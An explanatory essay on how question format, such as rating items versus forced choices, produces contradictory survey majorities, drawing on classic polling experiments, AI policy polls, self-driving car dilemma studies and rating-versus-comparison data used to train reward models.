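# Contradictory majorities in surveys, and how AI specifications should use public opinion

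## How one public can give two opposite majorities

Contradictory majorities occur when most people in one population appear, in surveys, to favor each of two positions that nobody could follow at the same time. They tend to appear when researchers ask about one issue in two ways, as a statement to rate and as a choice between two values. Pollsters have experimented with question wording since at least 1940, mostly on political topics. The problem now also matters to AI companies, because a company that bases rules for its system's behavior on public opinion can end up with opposite rules, depending on which question it asked.

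The American survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described a clear case in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. They wrote two opposite statements about crime and lawlessness in the United States. One blamed individuals more than social conditions, and the other said the reverse. Each respondent heard one of the statements and agreed or disagreed with it. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, report that 59.6% agreed with the statement blaming individuals and 43.2% disagreed with the statement blaming social conditions. If we leave out anyone who gave no opinion, 56.8% agreed that social conditions were more to blame, so a majority agreed with each statement.

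People who blame individuals and social conditions equally might consistently reject both statements, but this would not explain the crime result. They would add to the 43.2% who disagreed with the statement about social conditions and add nothing to the 59.6%, which would push the gap in the opposite direction from the one Schuman and Presser found. Schuman and Presser raised the possibility of consistently rejecting both statements when discussing an older pair, according to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), from a British site on survey design. A sensible person can disagree with both statements in that pair, one of which called it hardly fair to bring children into the world, while the other promised today's children a wonderful future.

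Schuman and Presser also ran a third version, which asked whether individuals or social conditions were more to blame. When everyone has to pick one of two answers, only one answer can win a majority. So unless the public split exactly in half, this version was bound to contradict one of the two majorities from the agree-disagree statements.

### Rating items and forced-choice items

The crime experiment used the two question formats that matter most here. One is the rating item, in which respondents say how much they agree with or support a statement, or how important it is, one statement at a time. An agree-disagree rating item is called a Likert item, after the American psychologist Rensis Likert, who published his technique in 1932. Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*,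 explain that researchers like Likert items because one scale fits almost any topic, so an interviewer can explain it once and then read out a long list of statements. Rating items can also use other scales, such as "extremely important" to "not important at all" for a question about how important abortion is to the respondent.

A forced-choice item makes the respondent pick one of two or more competing positions. Rating items instead let the respondent endorse freedom, safety, honesty and kindness without having to choose between them.

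A question that offers two sides can become a yes-or-no question about one side with very little rewriting. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues reworded a polling question about whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. Their yes-or-no version began "Wouldn't you agree" and mentioned only the "more united" side.

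Kalton and Schuman distinguish three degrees of balance in a question. A pollster can ask only whether people favor X. The pollster can also ask whether they favor or oppose X, which reminds them that opposition is possible, or name a real rival and ask whether they favor X or Y. Experimenters have generally found only small differences between the first two wordings. Naming a real rival often changes the results a great deal, though not always. It seems that people already know they can say no, and that their answers change when they see what they would get instead.

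Question format can also change which groups appear to hold a view. *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (Schuman and Presser, 1977) compared agree-disagree statements with forced-choice items in national samples, on topics including the causes of crime and the political role of women. For the agree-disagree statements, the link between people's opinions and their level of education depended on the form of the question. An analyst who asked essentially the same question in different forms could therefore reach different conclusions about how educated and less educated people differ. Relying on comparisons between groups instead of overall percentages therefore does not reliably avoid the effects of question format.

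### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is put rather than by what is at stake. In 1940, the pollster Elmo Roper ran a well-known experiment on public speeches against democracy. As Effortmark recounts, 54% of people asked whether the United States should "forbid" such speeches said yes. Of those asked whether it should "allow" them, only 25% said yes, which leaves 75% on the side of not allowing them. Forbidding a speech and not allowing it have the same effect, yet the choice of verb changed the result by about 20 points.

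Both of Roper's results still show a majority for restriction, so a legislator would have drawn the same conclusion from either one. Most framing effects are probably less dangerous than they look because they change the size of a majority but not its direction. Majorities are contradictory when the framing changes the direction as well.

Not every pair of contradictory majorities is clearly a framing effect, because the definition requires the stakes to be the same in both questions. Changing "forbid" to "not allow" plainly leaves the stakes the same. This is much less clear when one question asks about a single value and the other sets that value against a competing one, and researchers disagree about how to treat such pairs.

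### Two ways to run the comparison

Researchers usually test whether format matters with a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of the sample get different versions of a question, as in the crime experiment. Because the halves are random, they should hold the same opinions on average, so any large difference in their answers must come from the question.

A split-ballot experiment can show that two wordings of an opinion question produce different answers, but it usually cannot show which wording is better. If the question is about hourly pay, a researcher can check the answers against payroll records to see which wording produced more accurate ones. Kalton and Schuman point out that opinions have no such external record.

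The alternative is a within-person design, in which the same people answer both versions, so the researcher can count those who contradict themselves. Saris and colleagues built on such a design for surveys in the Netherlands, in which each respondent answers questions about several opinions in several formats. The drawback is that an early question can influence the answer to a later one. In a 1948 experiment, interviewers asked Americans whether Communist reporters should be free to work in the United States, and whether American reporters should be free to work in a country like Russia. They got far fewer "yes" answers when the question about Communist reporters came first. Schuman and Presser later repeated the experiment with the same result, but Effortmark notes that they never found a simple explanation for order effects in general.

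### Why AI developers ask the public

A specification is a written statement of how an AI system should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. Much of a specification concerns questions of values rather than engineering, such as how far an assistant should defer to its user. The staff who write it have no special authority on these questions, and they may not resemble the people it affects. Consulting the public lets the staff check their assumptions and gives people more reason to accept the rules.

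Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people want. Polls are one kind. Another is the comparison developers use to train AI models, in which a person picks the better of two responses. This comparison is a forced-choice item, although developers seldom call it that.

### The assistant example

In this invented example, a company writing a specification commissions a survey. In one item, respondents rate the statement that an AI assistant should follow the user's wishes even when it thinks the user is mistaken, and 68% agree. In the other, respondents must choose between following the user's wishes and protecting the user from harm. Here 42% choose the user's wishes and 58% choose protection.

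Suppose a user asks the assistant to move all her retirement savings into a single stock, and the assistant has good evidence that this will hurt her. If the company had seen only the rating item, it might well write a rule requiring the assistant to make the transfer, perhaps with a warning, whereas if it had seen only the forced choice, it might require the assistant to refuse. The company could truthfully claim majority support for either rule.

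How many people are behind the contradiction? If the same people answered both items, simple arithmetic gives a minimum. Take 100 respondents. 58 of them chose protection, and 32 did not agree with the statement about following the user's wishes. Even if all 32 are among the 58, there are 26 people left who chose protection and also agreed with the statement. In general, if *a* percent give one answer and *b* percent give the other, then at least

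*a* + *b* − 100

percent must have given both. In the assistant example this is 68 + 58 − 100 = 26%. The formula also shows that two majorities of the same respondents always overlap, since two numbers above 50 add up to more than 100.

The 26% is only a floor. The overlap can be as large as the smaller of the two majorities, which is 58%. These are the two extremes:

| Answers to the two items | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
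|---|---|---|
| Agreed with following wishes, chose protection | 26% | 58% |
| Agreed with following wishes, chose following wishes | 42% | 10% |
| Did not agree, chose protection | 32% | 0% |
| Did not agree, chose following wishes | 0% | 32% |

Both columns produce the same headline results, 68% and 58%, but they describe very different publics. In the left column, 74% of people gave consistent answers to the two items. In the right column only 10% did, because another 32% switched in the opposite direction. These people did not agree that the assistant should follow the user's wishes, but then chose following those wishes over protection. If the two answers were unrelated, the overlap would be about 39%. The company cannot tell from the published percentages which of these publics it is dealing with. To find out, it needs to ask the same people both questions and look at the full table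 of answers.

If two random halves of the sample each answered only one of the items, the company knows even less. No respondent saw both questions, so nobody can tell whether the 26% are young or old, well informed or guessing. The 26% becomes an estimate of the minimum share of the public who would agree with the statement if they got that version and would choose protection if they got the other. With 1,000 people in each half, sampling error could move it by about four points in either direction. The estimate applies only to people who see one version, because someone who sees both might notice the clash and change an answer.

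The same arithmetic works for the crime experiment, where 59.6% agreed with one statement and 56.8% agreed with its opposite. Those figures add up to 116.4%, so, sampling error aside, at least 16% of the public would have agreed with whichever statement the interviewer read to them.

### Four readings

There are four main explanations of why people answer this way, and more than one can be true of the same survey. The contradiction may be random error, because many respondents have no settled view and answer partly by chance. In that case, the totals reveal little about what the public wants. It may also reflect ambivalence, where people have real reasons for both sides and each question brings a different reason to mind. The question format may be at fault, for example because some people tend to agree with any statement in an agree-disagree item, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence.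 Or the two items may be different questions, one about whether the user's wishes should count and the other about which of two values should win, so a person can sincerely give both answers.

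## Opposing majorities in polls about AI policy

American polls have produced clearly contradictory majorities on preemption, a proposed federal law that would stop states from passing their own AI laws. The US Senate voted down one version by 99 to 1 in the summer of 2025, and Congress considered the idea again that November. Supporters and opponents both commissioned polls, and each side's polls showed a majority for its position.

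### Should Congress or the states regulate AI?

In late November 2025, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,978 registered voters for TechNet, a trade group for technology companies. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), respondents had to choose between two options "even if neither is exactly right". Seventy-one percent chose a single national development policy for AI, and 29% chose "50 individual states mandating their own development policies".

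The same month, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that has warned publicly against preemption, worked with YouGov to ask people whether they supported or opposed Congress using a military spending bill, the NDAA, to block states from regulating AI. *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* reports that 57% opposed this, 19% supported it and 24% were unsure. A member of Congress would probably have voted for preemption after seeing only TechNet's poll, and against it after seeing only the YouGov poll.

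The two questions differ in what people would get if they said no. Anyone who rejected TechNet's national policy had to accept 50 separate ones. In the YouGov question, people could reject preemption without accepting anything unpleasant, and the military bill may have given some of them another reason to object. TechNet's question also had no "don't know" option, but this explains only part of the gap. If 24% of its respondents had been unsure, drawn proportionally from both sides, about 54% would still have supported the national policy.

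TechNet asked its question twice. In between, respondents read a long series of statements, nearly all about the damage that conflicting state laws might do to startups, national security or competition with China. Support for the national policy then rose from 71% to 75%, and TechNet put the higher figure in its headline findings. The increase was small, so the arguments affected the result much less than the choice of alternatives did.

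Neither poll let people choose national and state rules together. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a survey of likely voters from the same week, did. In that survey, 53% wanted a minimum federal standard that states could add to, while 34% wanted a single national standard with no additions. It also found that 86% wanted developers to meet national safety standards before releasing new models. Many people who want national rules seem not to want them to replace state rules. TechNet's poll gives this reading some support, since 70% of its respondents agreed with a statement that national standards would be crucial and could still let states address their residents' concerns.

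This explains much of the contradiction but not all of it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which the AI Policy Institute, an organization that polls on advanced AI, offered three arrangements. In that poll, 16% would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let states act until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. The institute added the last two groups and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. It would be just as correct to add the first two and report that 66% wanted states to stop once Congress had acted. Yet Demand Progress found that a majority, 56% to 31%, favored letting states add rules even after Congress had set a minimum standard. The AI Policy Institute did not offer the option of a federal minimum that states could exceed, so people who wanted one had to pick something else.

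Answers to a plainer question suggest that there may be no settled majority. In YouGov's *Would you support or oppose the federal government blocking states* (2025), 14,928 adults answered a question that mentioned neither a military bill nor a replacement for state laws. None of the five answers drew more than 30%, and no two add up to more than half.

### The same principles in three formats

The nonprofit Fathom designed a survey to measure how support for AI safeguards changes when people have to give something up. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that Forbes Tate Partners ran it online with 2,036 people between January 29 and February 4, 2026. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, respondents first rated the importance of 20 principles for a good future with AI. Fathom then reworded principles to include a downside, such as accountability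 "even if this creates liability risks for companies". Finally, respondents chose between pairs of principles that might conflict.

Child safety received the highest importance rating, at 90%. Fathom reports this as the share who said "very important", whereas Axios reported that 90% called it "important" for someone to verify that AI products for children are safe before use. Fathom is more likely to be right, because it ran the survey and its account separates "very important" from "total importance" throughout.

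Fathom reports that support barely changed when the questions named a downside. 87% still rated accountability important, and 86% rated verification important even if it slowed innovation. These totals combine "very important" with a weaker answer, so they wouldn't show whether people moved from the first to the second. Respondents were also still rating principles rather than choosing between them. They could accept every downside, whether to companies, taxpayers or innovation in general, without giving up any other principle on the list.

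The either/or choices produced much closer results:

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| International coordination on AGI, or full US control of its own AI | 49% | 41% |
| Public AI infrastructure, or private companies | 50% | 37% |
| Shared decision-making, or leaving decisions to companies | 53% | 35% |
| Active support for workers, or letting the market adapt | 59% | 32% |
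| Work that keeps its meaning and economic security, or market forces | 66% | 23% |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could match people at most intellectual work. When the question included no trade-off, 83% of respondents supported slowing its development until people understand the risks better. Axios reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when cooperation meant that the United States would cede control.

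If the same people answered both questions, at least 34% wanted AGI slowed but did not choose international coordination, since 83% wanted it slowed and 51% did not choose coordination (83 + 51 − 100 = 34). These people are not necessarily inconsistent. They might want American companies to slow down under American law, or expect other countries to break an agreement. Coordination still led by 49% to 41%, but this was a narrow lead for one way of slowing AGI, compared with the strong support for slowing it at all.

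According to the executive summary of Fathom's *AI Governance*, the public split even on child safety when asked to choose between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster release with ongoing monitoring. Both options offer children some protection, so parents who rated child safety "very important" could still disagree about how to achieve it.

A principle can look stronger in a forced choice than in an importance rating. Public AI infrastructure was near the bottom of Fathom's importance ratings, with 36% calling it very important, but it beat private companies by 13 points when respondents had to choose. A person can think something is a low priority and still prefer it to the alternative.

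Fathom itself drew opposite conclusions about speed. In a heading in its online account, it wrote that Americans would give up some speed or innovation to get trustworthy and accountable AI. In its executive summary, it wrote that they want safeguards, but "not at the cost of speed, control, or American leadership". The heading fits the answers to rating questions that mentioned a downside, and the summary fits some of the answers to either/or questions.

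Gallup asked about the conflict between safety and speed more directly and got a much clearer answer. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, although 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Speed probably did so much better in Fathom's survey because Fathom's faster option for children's products came with monitoring, whereas Gallup's came with fewer rules.

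### Does the public want to slow AI down?

Most poll questions that ask people to rate a policy suggest that the public wants slower AI development. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 adults by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In the poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible".

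Anthropic's Public Record appears to show much less interest in slowing AI development. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for this project in November and December 2025. When asked for their top three measures for making sure that AI develops in humanity's interest, 47% chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm, 44% prioritizing safety over growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing AI development for safety (Anthropic, 2026).

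A measure can get a low share in a top-three question even if everyone supports it. If people supported all ten measures on a list and chose three at random, each measure would get about 30%. The 27% shows that slowing AI is a top-three priority for about a quarter of the public, but not how many of the others support it, oppose it or have no view. Some people may also have thought that "safety over growth" already covered slowing down, and so not chosen the more specific measure.

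Anthropic warns against a similar comparison elsewhere in its results. Curing disease was the most popular hope for AI, at 48%, and job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. But respondents could choose only three hopes, while they could flag every harm that concerned them, and Anthropic counted even "somewhat worried" as worry. So the two figures don't show that Americans fear AI more than they hope for benefits from it.

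Rating items have the opposite weakness, because respondents can support incompatible policies. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster Bryson Gillette's slides for the Future of Life Institute survey, ranks "regulation like software" above the immediate pause in total support. If at least 64% supported each, at least 28% supported both. Yet software companies can generally release a product without first proving that it is safe, which the pause would forbid. A legislator could use the ratings to show that most people find a pause acceptable, but not that they would choose it over lighter regulation.

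The majority for slowing down AI development may also depend on whether people can say that the current pace is fine. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. An AI Policy Institute poll from the same period found that 72% wanted to slow down and 8% wanted to speed up. Very few people in either survey wanted faster development.

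### Opinions that survive a change of wording

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey is the most direct evidence against exaggerating these effects. It tested federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, using five forced choices and three items that asked people to support or oppose a single proposal:

| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
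| Focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Support or oppose a formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
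| Support or oppose federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

Oversight won every time, averaging 68% in the forced choices and 65% in the support-or-oppose items. Naming an alternative evidently does not always reduce support for a policy. The effect depends on how attractive the alternative is, and few voters wanted no regulation at all.

The same survey also shows that majority support for a policy can depend on the alternative offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's. When the alternative was mandatory standards, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. A campaigner could quote a majority for or against the ban, but the answers fit a single ranking, with standards first, the ban second and no regulation third. The institute found a similar pattern when it asked about banning local data centers.

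The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) also found majority support for human control in both formats, using one sample of 1,004 likely voters. Of these, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. When respondents had to choose between a statement for human control and one for letting AI run with more independence, 77% chose control and 11% chose independence. The sponsor wrote both statements, and each combined several ideas, so the exact margin means little. But only a very large wording effect would reverse it.

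General attitudes toward AI are fairly stable as well. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Max Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm. Negative views led by more than five to one in Pew's survey and by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's, so the wording changed the size of the lead but not its direction.

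Roser's title is slightly too strong, because some narrower questions get positive answers. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it would make life worse. In TechNet's poll, 55% were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive impact on their own lives. Majorities in the Wisconsin survey also expected harmful unintended outcomes (69.5%) and valuable ones (51.7%). These views don't contradict each other, because one technology can produce both.

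### Sponsors and samples

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that survey results on AI depend heavily on question framing, sampling and timing. Many of the polls that politicians quote also come from organizations with a stake in the answer. Fathom's press release *Americans Want Trust, Accountability, and Independent Expertise as AI Guardrails* links its findings to state bills on independent verification of AI products, and verification was among the most popular principles in its survey. The Institute for Family Studies acknowledges in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that it has warned about preemption, but says it tried to word its questions as neutrally as possible.

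Sponsors can influence results by choosing the alternatives, even when they report every number accurately. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this complaint about Blue Rose Research, a firm whose report tested messages for Democrats. One of the firm's questions asked people to choose between help for American workers and incentives that would let technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* calls this a false choice, since productivity gains can benefit workers too. The objection is fair, and it also applies to TechNet's choice between one national policy and 50 separate ones, which left out the combination that most people in the Demand Progress poll preferred.

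ITIF also accuses the firm of burying its most balanced result, in which 44% of respondents were optimistic about AI's future and 41% were pessimistic. But when Blue Rose Research (2026) asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 39% were pessimistic and 18% were optimistic. Neither result alone fairly summarizes respondents' views.

How pollsters find respondents also affects the results. Roser included only surveys with probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random, and left out opt-in panels that anyone can join. He cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center asked the same question on its randomly recruited panel and got 3%. According to Pew, people who rush through surveys for the payment tend to give positive answers such as "yes" or "approve".

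Careless "yes" answers will raise agreement with almost any statement, but they should have less influence on a choice between two policies. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels, although it gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Its three agree-disagree items on keeping AI under control drew between 82% and 86% agreement, and those figures are probably less reliable than its forced-choice results. The broad result does not depend on opt-in panels, however. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a nationally representative survey in which 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

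### Which opinions flip and which hold

Opinions about AI policy seem most likely to flip when they concern a particular means, such as preemption or a ban, whose appeal depends on the alternative. Few people have had much reason to work out how Congress and the states should divide power. Blue Rose Research found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. With opinion so evenly divided, a pollster can create a majority by removing an option or making one sound unpleasant.

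Support for slowing AI is more robust. The level of support varies widely with the question format, but a low ranking for slowing AI among people's priorities isn't evidence that a majority wants to go faster, and few people say they want that when pollsters ask directly. Support for international coordination is less robust, because its lead was narrow even before Fathom's respondents learned that the United States might have to give up some control.

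The preference for safety rules over unregulated development is the most consistent result across these polls. It appears in both rating questions and forced choices, and in surveys by organizations with and without a campaign to promote. People can also hold this preference while finding an opposing argument convincing. In a University of Maryland survey, a majority was convinced by the argument that requiring companies to disclose how they trained certain AI systems would be government overreach, but 74% still favored the requirement.

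The most stable opinions are also the least specific. A large majority of Gallup's respondents wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security, but Gallup did not ask which rules.

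## When the format changes what people seem to want AI systems to do

Polls on preemption or a pause are about what governments should do about AI. Specification writers need to know what people want the AI system itself to do, especially when two values conflict. Researchers have studied this for self-driving cars since 2015, often asking about the same behavior in more than one way.

### Whom a self-driving car should spare

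The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided what a self-driving car should do when a deadly crash was unavoidable. Each scenario had exactly two outcomes, and visitors clicked on the one they preferred. In one scenario, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Visitors judged 13 scenarios in a session. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed almost 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories.

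The scenarios varied in nine ways, including the number of victims and their age, gender, fitness and social status. To separate these factors, the researchers used conjoint analysis, which compares how often people spare characters with a given feature and characters with the opposite feature, averaged over everything else in the scene. The probability of sparing the young was 0.49 higher than that of sparing the old. Since the car always spares one side, people spared the young roughly 75% of the time and the old 25%. Visitors also strongly preferred saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people.

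Awad and colleagues pointed out that the preference for sparing the young clashed with a 2017 rule from a German ethics commission that rejected any distinction based on personal features such as age. They warned that policymakers who gave children no special status would have to explain why, and would face a backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child. They did not argue, however, that cars should simply follow the public's preferences.

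The website gave visitors no way to say that age should not count. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this mattered in a split-ballot experiment with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. About half had to choose which of two groups the car should kill, as on the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Of the people given only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but 97.9% of those given the third option chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was also the most common answer to every other question except whether to save many people or few.

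The majority for saving women therefore becomes a majority for ignoring gender. Nobody has to be inconsistent to produce this result because, as in the poll on banning powerful AI, the answers fit a single ranking, here with equal treatment first, saving the woman second and saving the man third.

The 87.7% figure also makes the preference for women look stronger than it probably is. When two victims differ only in gender, even a very slight preference for saving the woman is enough to decide a respondent's answer, and that answer counts as much as one based on a strong preference. On the Moral Machine, where victims also differed in other ways, gender had a much weaker effect.

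Bigman and Gray asked readers to imagine that the Moral Machine had included race. The combined responses might have revealed a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wants self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues responded to this criticism in *Reply to*. They argued that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it, because each scenario involved at least one other moral difference. If millions had done so, age would have ended up at the bottom of the list. They also objected to the wording of the third option. The first two options stated that the car would kill someone, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. The same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

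Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this objection in a second study of 843 Americans. In that study, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender, fitness and status. But Awad and colleagues noted that support had fallen by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it.

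Telling a car to treat people equally regardless of age doesn't specify what it should do when it must hit someone. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) addressed this by replacing equal treatment with one of three definite rules: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. The table shows the share of people who chose the impartial option under each wording, using figures from both papers.

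| Wording of the impartial option | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the lives of both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a definite rule, such as staying on course | 89.5% | 41.2% |

For age, the majority flipped back once the impartial option was a definite rule. About 59% wanted the car to save the young, as visitors to the Moral Machine had, but this last study had only 102 participants, so the true figure could be close to half. The majority opposed considering gender under all three wordings. A car company could therefore be fairly confident that people in these countries don't want gender to decide who dies, but it could not rely on either majority about age.

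Support for the impartial option also depended on which rule it used. Averaged over dilemmas about age, gender and social status, 76% chose the impartial option when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating.

Awad and colleagues also collected answers in a format closer to a rating item. After making 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning that the factor should not count. Among the 585,531 people who used the sliders, the most common answer for age still favored the young, while for gender and fitness it was the midpoint. The researchers saw a clear gap between choices and sliders only for social status, where people favored high-status characters in the scenarios but chose equality on the slider.

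This understates the difference for gender. A weak preference for women and no preference are close together on a scale, but a rule based on the first would let gender break a tie, while a rule based on the second would forbid it. The sliders also started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers toward those choices. However, the pattern was similar when the researchers counted only the sliders that people had moved.

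### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

Three members of the Moral Machine team, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, had already found another kind of reversal that does not depend on a missing option. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015) reports their six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save, and averaged only 23% when it would save one.

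In another survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each of two kinds of car. The median was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to save more people, and 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. On average, the same people still rated the sacrifice as moral.

A median of 19 means that at least half of the participants gave a rating of 19 or lower. So most people approved of the self-sacrificing car, and most did not expect to buy one, which reverses the majority between the two questions. Participants weren't eager to buy the self-protective car either. In a survey where people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car, support for the self-sacrificing car only shrank. It received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people and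 33 as a car to buy.

Passing a law would not easily solve the problem. Participants' average agreement with legally requiring such sacrifices was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the final survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without the regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that the requirement could increase deaths overall if it led people to put off buying cars that are safer than human drivers.

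People switched from approval to reluctance when they answered as buyers instead of as moral judges. A change from a rating item to a forced choice cannot explain the switch, because they gave ratings in both roles. AI assistants could raise the same difficulty. Someone might think assistants in general should protect people from bad financial decisions, but still want their own assistant to do as it is told. The surveys are old and dealt with cars that nobody could yet buy, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

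### Ratings and comparisons in training data

Developers face the same choice of formats when they collect feedback for training language models. An annotator (the person or AI system judging the answers) can either pick the better of two answers or rate one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 7.

Developers use these judgments to train a reward model, which learns to predict how good an answer is. With ratings, it learns to predict the annotator's number. With comparisons, it gives each answer a score, written *g*, and estimates the probability that an annotator would prefer answer A to answer B as

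σ(*g*(A) − *g*(B)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers people preferred come out ahead. Developers can then use the reward model to pick the best of many answers or to train the language model further.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the two formats on answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that is now long out of date. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 both rated single answers and compared pairs. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons. If answer A got a 5 and answer B got a 4, they counted A as the winner, and if the ratings were the same, they counted a tie. They reported that the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time. Their detailed results allow a more precise account:

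| Result for the same pair of answers | Human annotators | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement involves ties. Two decent answers can easily get the same rating out of 7, even though an annotator who sees them side by side would pick one. The two formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of the human results, which is a lot given that both produced a winner in only 41.5% of cases. That means the winners were opposite in about a third of those cases, compared with half if the formats had been unrelated.

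Some of this disagreement would probably have appeared without any change of format. Bansal and colleagues measured how well human annotators agreed with each other on comparisons, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Scored the same way, the two formats agree about 63% of the time (40.6 plus half of 45.0). The figures are not fully comparable, since the first comes from comparing a single annotator with the majority of three others. But they suggest that changing the format made about as much difference as changing the annotator.

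People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A small survey in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that ratings can also shift when only the wording of a prompt changes.

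Format seems to affect what annotators pay attention to. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, people comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating the answers marked the dense one down for its density. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with raters favoring dense answers and people who compare answers caring more about accuracy. So annotators can apply different standards in the two formats, but these examples don't establish which format favors dense answers.

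The researchers also trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Alpaca generated 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers kept the one that each reward model scored highest. When people compared these answers directly with those of an older OpenAI model, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated the answers separately, the gains over Alpaca without a reward model were 5 points with the one trained on ratings and 4.3 with the one trained on comparisons.

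Training on comparisons thus had an advantage of about six points when the test used comparisons and none when it used ratings. This is a case of shrinking, since a difference of 0.7 points is too small to count as a reversal and neither version of Alpaca beat the OpenAI model most of the time. The choice of test could still change what a developer does, because a team would think comparisons were better training data only if it tested with comparisons.

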